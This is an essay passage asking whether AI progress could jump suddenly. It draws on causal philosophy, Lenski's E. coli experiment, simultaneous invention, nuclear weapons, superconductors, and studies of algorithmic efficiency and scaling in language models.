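None of this refutes the pictures if they are meant only to show that a small cause can have a large effect. Some people feel that a minor change to an AI system can't have enormous consequences, because large effects need large causes. A walker who releases 300 tonnes of snow is a counterexample, and one counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim. Used this way, the pictures don't prove too much, because nobody has claimed that small causes usually have large effects.

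Rob Bensinger, another participant in the discussion that Christiano and colleagues published, took this defence further. He said that physics doesn't depend on what humans find impressive, so he couldn't see what would force the first version of every technology to have a small effect. He imagined someone in 1800 who learns that a new branch of physics will one day make possible a bomb that can destroy a city. That person would need to know about the physics to estimate how much more than a city the bomb might destroy, and the past growth of ships and buildings would be almost no help.

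Shah agreed that news of an entirely new kind of physics should move the estimate a long way from the base rate. But he thought that if large, immediate effects have been rare in many fields, there is probably a common reason, even if nobody knows what it is, and it may apply to AI as well. He saw nothing about AI comparable to the discovery of new physics, because he wasn't convinced that general intelligence differs in kind from what neural networks already do.

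Bensinger replied that human beings are the relevant discovery, because general intelligence has already taken over the world once. Worrying about the base rate at that point is like walking into a bookshop and fearing that it has no books because most shops don't sell them. The human example supports the view that AI with human-like generality would eventually have huge effects. It is much weaker evidence that the first such AI would be far ahead of the system just before it, which a jump requires.

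Yudkowsky objected to how critics use history. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, he found it hard to tell two kinds of argument apart in Grace's writing. In the first, critics use the average progress of technology to learn how effort turns into results in processes similar to AI research. In the second, they put AI in a reference class, a set of cases supposed to be alike, and "demand big proof burdens" from anyone who expects it to behave differently. He has a point about the second kind, because what we should expect depends on which class we choose. Technologies seldom jump, but AI can also be classed as a new form of general intelligence, and the one earlier member of that class transformed the planet.

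The burden is lighter than it sounds, however, if the base rate is only a starting point. To reach even odds, someone who starts at 5% needs evidence that is 19 times as likely if AI is going to jump as if it isn't. For someone who starts at 14%, the ratio is only about six. Fermi's neutron counts were much stronger evidence than that, because they would have looked different in a pile that was nowhere near its threshold. Comparing AI research to Fermi's pile should hardly change the estimate, because a writer could make the comparison equally well whether or not AI research had a threshold.

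## What had to be in place before small causes had large effects?

Critics say that arguments for a sudden leap in AI describe the trigger but leave out the preconditions. In a few cases from biology and the history of technology, researchers can work out what a small cause needed to have its large effect, and whether another small cause would have had the same effect.

### Causes and conditions

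Suppose investigators conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, points out that the short circuit was neither necessary nor sufficient for the fire. An overturned oil stove could have set the house alight too, and the short circuit would have been harmless if there had been no flammable material nearby, or if there had been a sprinkler in the right place. Mackie, a philosopher, thinks the investigators mean something more complicated. The short circuit belonged to a set of conditions that together were enough to start a fire, and the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. In simplified form, a fire breaks out exactly when:

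(short circuit and flammable material and no sprinkler) or (some other sufficient set) or …

Mackie calls the short circuit an "inus" condition, short for an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result.

Under this definition, the other members of the short circuit's set are inus conditions too, including the flammable material and the absence of a sprinkler. Which one people call "the cause" depends on what they are comparing, which Mackie calls the causal field. If a man develops skin cancer after exposure to radiation, the radiation may explain why he has it now and didn't before, but not why he has it when other men with the same exposure don't.

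When a footstep sets off an avalanche, the footstep explains why the slope slid today and not yesterday. But if people safely crossed a dozen other slopes that day, the weak layer in its snow explains why this slope slid. Asking whether AI will jump is like asking why this slope slid and the others didn't, because most fields with plenty of small ideas don't jump.

Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. A triggering cause comes just before the effect, while a structuring cause is whatever made that trigger capable of producing that effect. In Dretske's example, moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, but the cursor responds to the mouse at all because of the computer's hardware and programming. In the terms used here, structuring causes create preconditions, and they may do so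 long before anything visible happens.

### The replacement test

Suppose three different triggers, T1, T2 and T3, would each work with the same precondition, P. The jump then happens when:

(T1 and P) or (T2 and P) or (T3 and P)

which is the same as (T1 or T2 or T3) and P. Without T1, there are still two ways for the jump to happen. Without P, there are none.

This suggests testing whether other triggers that might have come along would also have caused the jump, and whether any trigger would have worked without the precondition. The critics' charge is strongest when other triggers would have worked, but only with the precondition in place.

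Mackie discusses a crime that fits this pattern. Smith and Jones commit it, but if they hadn't, the head of their criminal organization would have sent other members to do it. Smith and Jones still caused the crime, but a detective who wanted to predict it would have done better to study the organization.

If one trigger were lost, another would usually turn up eventually, so a trigger's importance depends on how long its replacement would take. If suitable triggers arrive at random ten times a year, losing one delays the jump by about five weeks on average. If they arrive once a century, the average delay is a century, and the person who supplied the trigger made a large difference.

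Human history can't be rerun, so historians have to guess at the answers. Biologists who study bacteria can run the test.

### An experiment that could be restarted

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor. Every day, his laboratory moved 1% of each population into fresh liquid, where the bacteria multiplied a hundredfold before the next transfer. Every 500 generations, the laboratory froze a sample that it could later revive.

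The liquid contained a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and about twelve times as many molecules of citrate, which they can break down inside the cell but normally can't bring in when oxygen is present. Each population went through billions of mutations, enough for typical one-step changes to occur many times, yet for more than 30,000 generations none of the twelve populations could live on citrate. One population had produced weak citrate users by generation 31,500, and soon after generation 33,000 it grew to several times its earlier size.

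Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested two explanations for the new ability. It might have needed one extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations. If the first explanation were right, bacteria from any point in the population's history should be equally likely to evolve the ability again, whereas under the second, bacteria from later generations should do so more often.

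The team revived frozen bacteria from this population and ran three experiments. In the first, 72 new populations evolved for about 3,700 generations under the original conditions. In the other two, the team spread huge numbers of cells on plates of citrate and waited 59 days in one case and 45 in the other for colonies to appear. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, gives the counts, which are grouped here by starting generation:

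| Starting generation | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 0 of 6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 200 |
| 5,000–15,000 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 600 |
| 20,000 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 | 2 of 200 |
| 25,000 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 200 |
| 27,000–29,000 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 60 | 2 of 600 |
| 30,000–30,500 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 200 |
| 31,000–31,500 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 60 | 2 of 400 |
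| 32,000–32,500 | 2 of 12 | 5 of 60 | 2 of 400 |
| Total | 4 of 72 | 5 of 340 | 8 of 2,800 |

All 17 successes started from generation 20,000 or later. If all attempts within each experiment had been equally likely to succeed, there would have been only about a 2% chance that all 852 attempts from earlier generations failed. Blount used a more sensitive test, comparing the average starting generation of the successful attempts with the average for all attempts. The difference was clear in the first two experiments. In the third and largest, chance alone would have produced a difference at least that large about 8% of the time, but the probability for the three experiments combined was below one in 10,000.

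The ancestor's rate of mutation to citrate use was too low to measure. Blount found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells. A rate high enough to produce three on average would have had only a 5% chance of producing none, so the true rate is probably below three in 8.4 trillion, or about 3.6 in ten trillion per cell per generation.

So the precondition mattered, but the trigger was also hard to reproduce. Only nine of 472 attempts succeeded even when they started from generations 32,000 and 32,500, so a population that met the precondition could still go a long time before the trigger occurred.

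### What the enabling changes were

Blount, Barrick and colleagues identified the trigger in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012) by sequencing the genomes of 29 samples. *E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is inactive when oxygen is present. A copying error duplicated a short stretch of DNA and placed one copy of this gene next to a genetic switch that works in oxygen, which turned the gene on.

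The team also traced where the enabling mutations had arisen. By generation 20,000 the population had split into three coexisting branches. Bacteria from all three could evolve citrate use in the restarts, but those from the branch that had originally evolved it did so much more often, in eight of the 37 samples tested compared with four of 152 from the other two. Blount and colleagues concluded that at least two enabling mutations had occurred, one before the branches separated and another in the branch that originally evolved citrate use.

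The researchers then supplied the trigger artificially by giving bacteria many copies of the rearranged gene. With these copies, even the ancestor could grow on citrate, though poorly. The enabling mutations were therefore not strictly required, at least when the trigger was much stronger than the one that had evolved naturally.

The natural trigger was very weak. With one copy of the rearranged gene, bacteria from the successful branch took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to start growing on citrate, but in the original experiment they were transferred every 24 hours. Their advantage over bacteria without the rearranged gene was about 1%. The duplication triggered the ability to use citrate, but the population jumped in size only after further mutations, including extra copies of the same stretch of DNA, had improved that ability.

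Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, complicated the account of the preconditions. They inserted a single active copy of the gene into bacteria from many points in the population's history and measured its effect on their ability to compete. The gene gave the ancestor an advantage of about 1%, although the evidence for any benefit was weak. It gave bacteria almost identical to the first citrate users an advantage of 2.4%. It was harmful in 11 of 23 samples from the generations in between, and in five of those 11 it reduced competitive fitness by more than 20%.

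If the trigger was slightly useful from the start, something else must have kept it from spreading. Leon and colleagues think competition held it back at first, because other mutations helped the bacteria much more by improving their growth on glucose. For example, if a citrate user leaves 1% more descendants per generation than ordinary bacteria and a better glucose eater leaves 5% more, the ratio of glucose eaters to citrate users grows about 115,000-fold in 300 generations. Later, some lines picked up mutations that made the trigger harmful. Citrate use became likely only when a line had avoided those mutations or repaired their effects, and when growth on glucose was improving slowly enough for bacteria with a small advantage to survive.

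On this account, some of the preconditions were absences, like the missing sprinkler in Mackie's fire, and these are easy to overlook. A forecaster who listed only the parts needed for citrate use would have judged the ancestor almost ready, but citrate use took 31,500 generations to evolve.

The Scientist's *Similar Data, Different Conclusions* reported a dispute over the delay. Lenski's group attributed it to the slow build-up of enabling mutations. In 2016 the microbiologists Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich replied that the experimental conditions were responsible. They selected directly for citrate use and obtained 46 citrate-using mutants, some in as few as 12 generations. Only the strain whose transporter gene they had deleted produced none. This clearly supports the second half of the replacement test, because no trigger worked without the gene.

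Minnich and Hovde (2025) note in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* that Lenski's experiment has produced no further citrate users in another 20 years. This is compatible with their own result if daily transfers to fresh glucose remove weak citrate users before they can spread. But the transfers can't be the whole explanation, because Blount also left ancestral bacteria on citrate for weeks and found no citrate users. The environment was evidently one of the preconditions, and changing it could make the same trigger far easier to replace.

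### Simultaneous invention

When people make the same discovery independently, historians can see what would have happened without one of them. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone (Bell and Gray). They suggested that the steamboat was inevitable once there were boats and steam engines.

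The precondition is sometimes easy to date. Dutch spectacle makers were offering telescopes by 1608. Within about three years, Thomas Harriot in England, Galileo in Italy, and Johannes Fabricius and Christoph Scheiner in Germany had all observed sunspots through one. None of them could have made these observations without the telescope, but the discovery would hardly have been delayed if any one of them had looked elsewhere.

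The sociologist Robert Merton extended this argument in a 1961 paper on single and multiple discoveries. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 multiple discoveries; 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and 34 had four or more. Merton suspected that many apparently single discoveries would also have been multiple, because researchers often abandon a project when someone else publishes first.

Critics object that these lists count different things as the same invention. The economist Jacob Schmookler complained that Ogburn and Thomas confused broad types of invention with individual ones. Their steamboat entry covers several inventors whose boats differed in design and appeared over more than 20 years. The historian Thomas Kuhn found a similar problem with the conservation of energy, which historians often credit to several people in the 1830s and 1840s. Each had grasped some part of what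 physicists later combined into one principle, but they had not all said the same thing.

This objection matters for the replacement test, because a substitute counts only if it would have had much the same effect. A loose definition makes triggers look easier to replace than they were. Gray's telephone could probably have replaced Bell's. But the Marquis de Jouffroy ran a steamboat in France in 1783 without starting a lasting business, so his boat was no substitute for Robert Fulton's, which began commercial service in 1807.

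Even a perfect list of multiple discoveries wouldn't show that discoveries are inevitable. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discoverers to blindfolded people reaching for apples on a tree. All the apples are ripe, but two people may reach for the same one while nobody reaches for another. If people reach at random, and an average of m people reach for each apple, the ratio of apples reached for by three people to those reached for by two is m/3. Merton counted 51 discoveries made by three people and 179 made by two, so m is about 0.85. At that average, two or more people reach for about 21% of the apples, one person reaches for 36%, and nobody reaches for 43%.

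Under this model, there could be hundreds of multiple discoveries even if the world missed many others that were equally ready to be made. But the model is too simple, because it predicts far fewer discoveries with five or more discoverers than Merton found. This suggests that some discoveries are much easier to reach than others. Simultaneous invention is therefore good evidence that triggers are often replaceable, especially for the discoveries on the lists, but we can learn little from it about discoveries that nobody else was about to make.

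### Nuclear weapons

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin with equipment that fit on a table, found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Within weeks the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split, a process they called fission. Less than seven years later, in July 1945, the United States tested an atomic bomb.

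Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, writes that in 1940 nobody had ever made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT by weight. By 1945 the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful, and by 1960 it was 5 million times as powerful. The 1945 figure matches the Nagasaki bomb, which weighed about 4.7 tonnes and released as much energy as about 21,000 tonnes of TNT.

Splitting all the atoms in a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about as much energy as 18,000 tonnes of TNT. Uranium had contained that energy since before the Earth formed, and Hahn and Strassmann's experiment added nothing to it. Nuclear weapons resemble avalanches in that both release energy that was stored before the trigger.

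Someone else would probably have discovered fission within a few years if its discoverers had not. Fermi's group in Rome had bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and almost certainly split some of it without realizing. In Paris, Irène Joliot-Curie and Pavle Savić came close to the discovery in 1938. When the news spread in January 1939, several laboratories confirmed fission within weeks, using equipment they already had.

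Making a bomb took far more than knowing about fission. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that best sustains a fast chain reaction. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, had to separate uranium-235 from the rest or make plutonium in reactors. By the end of 1945, the project had cost about $1.9 billion. More than 80% of that went on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced the uranium-235 and plutonium, and about 4% went on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

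Because the discovery of fission was published early, it provides a rough natural experiment. By mid-1939, physicists in Germany, France, Britain, the Soviet Union, Japan and the United States knew about it, so the same trigger had reached countries with very different resources and priorities. Only the United States, with British and Canadian help, had a bomb by 1945. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, aided by spies in the American project, and Britain in 1952. The comparison is imperfect, because governments also differed in how seriously they took the idea and how badly the war disrupted their work. But differences in who knew about fission can't easily explain why some countries built a bomb sooner than others.

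The nuclear case therefore supports the critics' charge. A cheap discovery led to an enormous jump, but only after one of the most expensive engineering projects in history. The experiment in Berlin came before most of that spending and showed governments where to spend, so it was not the last event before the jump. Although the project was secret, outsiders who could see the factories would have had some warning of the bomb.

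### Two different discontinuities

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons can also confuse two different events. Writers such as Yudkowsky compare AI with a uranium pile passing k = 1. Grace points out that this has little to do with the historical jump in explosives. A pile's behaviour changes suddenly as someone adds material to it, whereas the historical jump was a sudden improvement in the best explosive people could make.

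A chain reaction and a jump in explosive power could each have occurred without the other. Older explosives also work by chain reactions, in which burning material sets off its neighbours, but they improved gradually for centuries. Grace attributes the jump of 1945 to the move from chemical to nuclear energy. The two sources differ enormously in scale, and weapon makers had no intermediate source to use. She sees no obvious counterpart to this gap in AI.

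Grace argues that the pile's threshold doesn't fully explain the jump. A nuclear explosion needs a minimum amount of fissile material, which may be why there were no feeble nuclear weapons to fill the gap. But this threshold held nobody back before 1938, because nobody knew that concentrating uranium mattered, so it could at most have squeezed the gains of the next seven years into one moment. If nuclear weapons had instead improved steadily over those years, each one would still have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

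This reply is convincing about the size of the jump. It doesn't settle whether AI research itself could behave like a pile, but the history of bombs doesn't support the claim that it could. The 1945 jump is evidence that progress can leap when people gain access to a much larger source of energy. To use it as evidence about AI, a forecaster would need to name the equivalent source and show that there is no intermediate source between it and the methods already in use.

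### High-temperature superconductors

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Physicists measure these temperatures in kelvins (K), which count up from absolute zero. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered the effect in 1911 in mercury, which superconducts below 4.2 K. By 1973 the record had risen to 23.2 K, for a compound of niobium and germanium, and it stayed there for 13 years.

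In January 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at an IBM laboratory near Zurich, cooled a ceramic made of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen and saw its resistance begin to fall steeply at about 35 K. Early in 1987, teams in Alabama and Houston led by Maw-Kuen Wu and Paul Chu replaced the lanthanum with yttrium and observed superconductivity at about 93 K. Liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 K, could therefore cool the new material, and it is far cheaper than the liquid helium that earlier superconductors needed.

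Between 1911 and 1973 the record temperature rose by 19 K, or about 0.31 K a year. The 1986 result added 11.8 K, equal to about 38 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the 13 years since 1973 gives a jump of about 25 years. The average rate from 1911 to 1986 was 0.41 K a year, so the further 58 K added in 1987 was equal to about 141 years of progress. Subtracting the one year that had passed gives a jump of about 140 years. The practical benefits came more slowly because the new materials were brittle and hard to turn into wire.

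By most standards, the cause was small. Bednorz and Müller were a team of two with a modest budget, and making their superconducting ceramic required little more than mixing powders and heating them in a furnace. But they drew on a lot of earlier work. Kamerlingh Onnes had first liquefied helium in 1908, and physicists had since developed reliable ways to measure resistance at low temperatures. Other researchers had found a few oxides that superconduct, at up to about 13 K. The compound itself came from chemists in Caen, France, who had described it in print in 1985 because they were interested in its other electrical properties.

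The two men could not have made their measurement without those materials and methods, but these had been available for some time. In 1981 the Caen group had described a closely related compound, with strontium instead of barium. It later turned out to superconduct at nearly 40 K, but nobody had checked. Laboratories had had liquid nitrogen, which was cold enough to reveal the 93 K superconductor, since the end of the nineteenth century. Researchers mostly lacked a reason to look. Most were studying metals and alloys, and many doubted that anything could superconduct much above 30 K. Bednorz and Müller themselves spent more than two years on other oxides without success.

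Their discovery may therefore have been hard to replace. If they had given up in 1985, someone else might have cooled one of these compounds a year later or ten years later; we can't tell which. Without Wu and Chu, the second and larger jump would probably still have come within weeks. By the end of 1986, groups in Tokyo and Houston had confirmed the first result, and many laboratories were substituting one element for another. In February 1987 a group in Beijing also announced a superconductor made of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen.

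These two steps fit Christiano's argument about crowded fields, but they also show its limits. Almost nobody was searching for superconducting oxides before 1986, so an idea that was easy to test stayed untested. The first success drew in many researchers, who found something much better almost at once. The first discovery had become a precondition for the second, which is why the bigger jump came from the trigger that was easier to replace.

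### Ready and still waiting

The criticism that the pictures hide preconditions is correct in each of these cases. The mutation could turn on a transporter gene only because the gene was already there, and experiments with neutrons could not have produced a bomb without plants to make the fissile material. Mentioning only the trigger is most misleading in the nuclear case, where the discovery was cheap and widely shared and nearly all of the money was spent on other things. It is less misleading for the superconductors of 1986, because many laboratories had access to the materials and equipment but only one pair of researchers used them in this way.

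It is hard to tell from a single case how easily a trigger could have been replaced. Suppose that suitable triggers arrive at random once the preconditions are in place, and that the first took five years to arrive. The average wait could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 months to nearly 200 years, because a single wait can be much shorter or longer than the average. The five years between the first Caen compound and the IBM measurement are therefore weak evidence about how long a replacement would have taken. Having several independent discoverers, as with fission and sunspots, narrows the range, and restarting the process many times narrows it further.

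A long period without a jump is also ambiguous, because either the preconditions or the trigger may be missing. From generation 20,000, some of the bacteria in Lenski's flask were able to evolve citrate use, but the flask looked much as it had before for another 11,000 generations. Blount and colleagues know of no visible trait that marks these bacteria. They detected the earlier change only by thawing old samples and trying thousands of times to make the jump happen again.

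## How small were the causes of AI's own breakthroughs?

AI researchers can change one ingredient of a neural network, start again and compare the results, roughly as Lenski did with frozen bacteria. AI's advances therefore test the role of small causes more directly than bombs or superconductors do, at least for systems cheap enough to train repeatedly. Some of these advances were new methods for building a system from scratch, while others were minor changes to a system already trained.

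### AlexNet and the transformer

Three people at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports that it had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.3 million images. Training took less than a week on two gaming graphics cards. In that year's ImageNet contest, the right label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

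The winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, an improvement of 2.4 points. At that rate, AlexNet's further 10.5-point improvement would have taken about 4.4 years. It came after one year, so AlexNet was a little over three years ahead of the trend. Two contests make a very short trend, but the figure is well below AI Impacts' ten-year minimum.

AlexNet was cheap for its team to build, but it relied on earlier work. Fei-Fei Li had started the ImageNet collection in 2006, and people had since labelled more than 14 million pictures by hand. Networks of this type dated from the 1980s, and chip makers had developed fast graphics cards for video games. A group in Switzerland had already won smaller image contests in 2011 with similar networks on graphics cards, so by the replacement test, AlexNet was probably an easily replaced trigger.

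In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The previous standard design, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), reads a text one word at a time and carries a summary forward. A transformer compares the words with one another directly and can learn from all of them at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. The largest of the first transformers took three and a half days to train on one machine with eight graphics chips. It scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German translation test, about two points above the previous best. Translation systems had used this kind of word comparison, called attention, since 2014, and the first transformers learned from millions of sentences that people had already translated.

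The transformer brought a gain of only two points on a translation test. Later experiments suggest that it was a much larger advance than that, but that much of its benefit appeared only as computing power grew.

### Taking the improvements out again

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which inventions made language models more efficient. It starts from an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the methods of 2023 need only one 22,000th of the arithmetic operations that the methods of 2012 would need for the same result.

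The team trained a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more computing the network then needed to predict text equally well. Most components made little difference:

| Modern component | Efficiency gain over the older version |
|---|---|
| Position of normalization, a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | 1.87× |
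| Optimizer, the rule for adjusting the parameters | 1.67× |
| Way of marking word order | 1.44× |
| Activation function, the formula that shapes each artificial neuron's output | 1.17× |
| Type of normalization | 1.09× |
| Schedule for the size of the adjustments | Less than 1.05× |

Even these figures overstate the total. Multiplying the separate gains from four of the changes since 2017 gives a predicted improvement of 3.55-fold, but reverting all four together made only a 1.33-fold difference. For the full change from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the same method predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that components suit the design around them, so an old part does more damage in a modern network than it did in its original setting.

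They then added published estimates for improvements that are hard to test in a small network. Better training text might contribute a factor of three, and better ways of dividing text into units about 1.6. A mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some parts of the network for each word, might contribute a factor of two. Combined with the gains from the small experiments, these come to about 76-fold, which is still a factor of 290 below the 22,000-fold estimate.

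### Gains that grow with the budget

A scale-dependent improvement, one whose benefit grows with the computing power used, could close that gap. To look for one, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million. They described each design's results with a power law:

avoidable error = A × (operations used in training)^(−α)

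Avoidable error here is a standard measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, minus the part no model could remove. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.089 for a transformer with the older components, so using ten times as much computing cut avoidable error by about 14% for the LSTM and 19% for the transformer.

Because of that small difference, every tenfold increase in the transformer's computing budget roughly doubles its advantage on the fitted lines. The advantage here is how many times as much computing an LSTM would need to match it. For the older-style transformer, it is about 6.5-fold at 10^15 operations and about 1,300-fold at 10^22, near the budget of a notable model in 2023. By contrast, the team found almost no difference in slope between the older transformer and the modern one, so the improvements since 2017 seem to be worth about the same at every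 scale.

The other scale-dependent change was a new rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and training text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to put most of any extra computing into bigger models. With a hundred times the budget, a developer following their rule would make the model about 29 times as large and use 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study recommended increasing both about tenfold. The two rules work about equally well at moderate scales, but their results diverge at larger ones. The new rule is simple, but DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find it.

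With a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, Gundlach and colleagues account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, they give each one's share on a logarithmic scale:

| Source of the gain | Size | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other improvements counted | 2.6× | 12% |

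The result partly fits the explanations based on small causes, because two ideas account for most of the total. But those ideas needed a growing supply of computing to have that effect. The computing used by notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 each year, so the transformer's lead over the LSTM kept widening even without improvements to the transformer. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a series of mixture-of-experts transformers with identical designs and growing computing budgets would appear to improve by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers.

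This also explains why such an idea can look minor at first. If the first version of a new design is so badly tuned that it wastes five-sixths of its computing, a 7.9-fold advantage shrinks to 1.3-fold, which is easy to dismiss as noise. With a 1,300-fold advantage, the same version would still be more than 200 times as efficient as its rival. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the transformer could not have stayed undiscovered for long while budgets were growing, since even an awful implementation would by now easily beat an LSTM. Large computers are thus a precondition both for the benefit and for noticing it. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might even do worse than existing ones in small tests but better in large ones, so researchers with small budgets would reject them.

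It is unclear whether the transformer was a jump of ten years or more. Gundlach and colleagues estimated its advantage over the LSTM at about 77-fold at 2017 budgets. That equals about four years of progress at the average rate Ho's team estimated, 2.83-fold a year. The other improvements contributed 2.6-fold in total, mostly in the six years after 2017, and at that rate the transformer's advantage equals about 27 years of progress. AI Impacts' definition uses the rate before the advance, which the study did not measure.

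The full gain did not arrive in 2017. It grew as developers bought more chips, and it could have come at once only if enough chips had already been available. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which a better algorithm improves AI only as far as there is enough training compute to use it, so even many brilliant ideas would have little effect until developers had the computers.

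### How far the lines can be trusted

The study's weak point is that it draws conclusions about frontier budgets from much smaller experiments. The final runs took three days on eight graphics chips. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, points out that the LSTM runs used fewer than 10^17 operations, so the results for frontier budgets extend the trend lines by about five orders of magnitude. Nobody knows whether the lines stay straight that far.

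To test how much this matters, Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the predicted errors at 10^16 operations fixed. The total gain then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent ideas still made up most of it, so that finding is better supported than the size of the total gain. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs. Better settings for the LSTM could narrow the gap.

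Epoch AI's main alternative explanation is better training data. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart but have broadly similar designs. At the Epoch writer's best guess of a tenfold efficiency gain each year, the later model would be about a million times as efficient, and the design changes seem too modest to explain that. Over that time, developers replaced raw web pages with heavily filtered and often artificial text, chosen to suit the tasks they cared about. The writer also notes that improvements that depend on scale can't easily explain why models got better over a recent year in which training budgets grew little.

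A later experiment supports the emphasis on data, at least for small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author took a public model design and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on the combinations. With budgets of 10^19 operations, the newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and the newer designs improved it 3.7-fold. They judged the models by ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

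This contradicts Gundlach and colleagues less than it may seem to. The 2019 design was GPT-2, which is already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the switch to the transformer, the step that mattered most in their study. Both teams found only modest gains from the many improvements to the transformer since then. Patel and his co-author also measured the newest design and the newest data together, and their yearly figure of 1.57-fold implies a joint gain of about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would predict 44-fold, so here too the separate gains overstate the combined one.

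They warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well. In their view, much design work was valuable mainly because it made very large training runs possible, by stopping them from breaking down or running out of memory. An experiment that compares efficiency in small runs can't detect that benefit.

Other results suggest the transformer was not the last scale-dependent improvement. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts designs as a twofold gain at any scale, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with the computing budget, one reporting a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), Chen, Vegesna and colleagues enlarged a network during training. Their 7.4-billion-parameter model matched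 a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of standard tests with about a twentieth of the computing, and the saving increased with scale. If that continues at larger budgets, developers with more computing will benefit more from this fairly simple change to the training procedure.

Most estimates of yearly efficiency gains still assume that scale makes no difference. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives gains of four- to fivefold a year for two families of Llama models, but had too little data to test the assumption. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a figure of 3.22-fold a year, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 6.8, based on the falling price of reaching a given score on graduate-level science questions. These figures describe progress made while budgets were rising, so they are a poor guide to what new ideas would achieve if budgets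 stayed flat.

### Changing a model that already exists

The smallest causes in AI are changes made after a model is finished. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding the words "Let's think step by step" to a question raised the score of an OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, from 17.7% to 78.7% on a set of arithmetic word problems. On a harder set, the score rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. Smaller models gained little from the change. The added words contain no arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to do the steps when it wrote them out.

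Developers later used reinforcement learning to train this kind of behaviour into models. In a common method, the model answers a question several times and a program checks each final answer. Each attempt then receives a score relative to the rest of its group:

relative score = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ spread of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the words in the correct attempts more likely and the words in the wrong ones less likely.

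The method also requires a model that already succeeds some of the time. If a model answers a question correctly once in 10,000 tries, a group of eight attempts will almost always score all zeros, and the model will learn nothing. If it succeeds 5% of the time, about a third of the groups will contain at least one success. Forethought cites this as a reason to think that reinforcement learning works badly or not at all below a certain scale.

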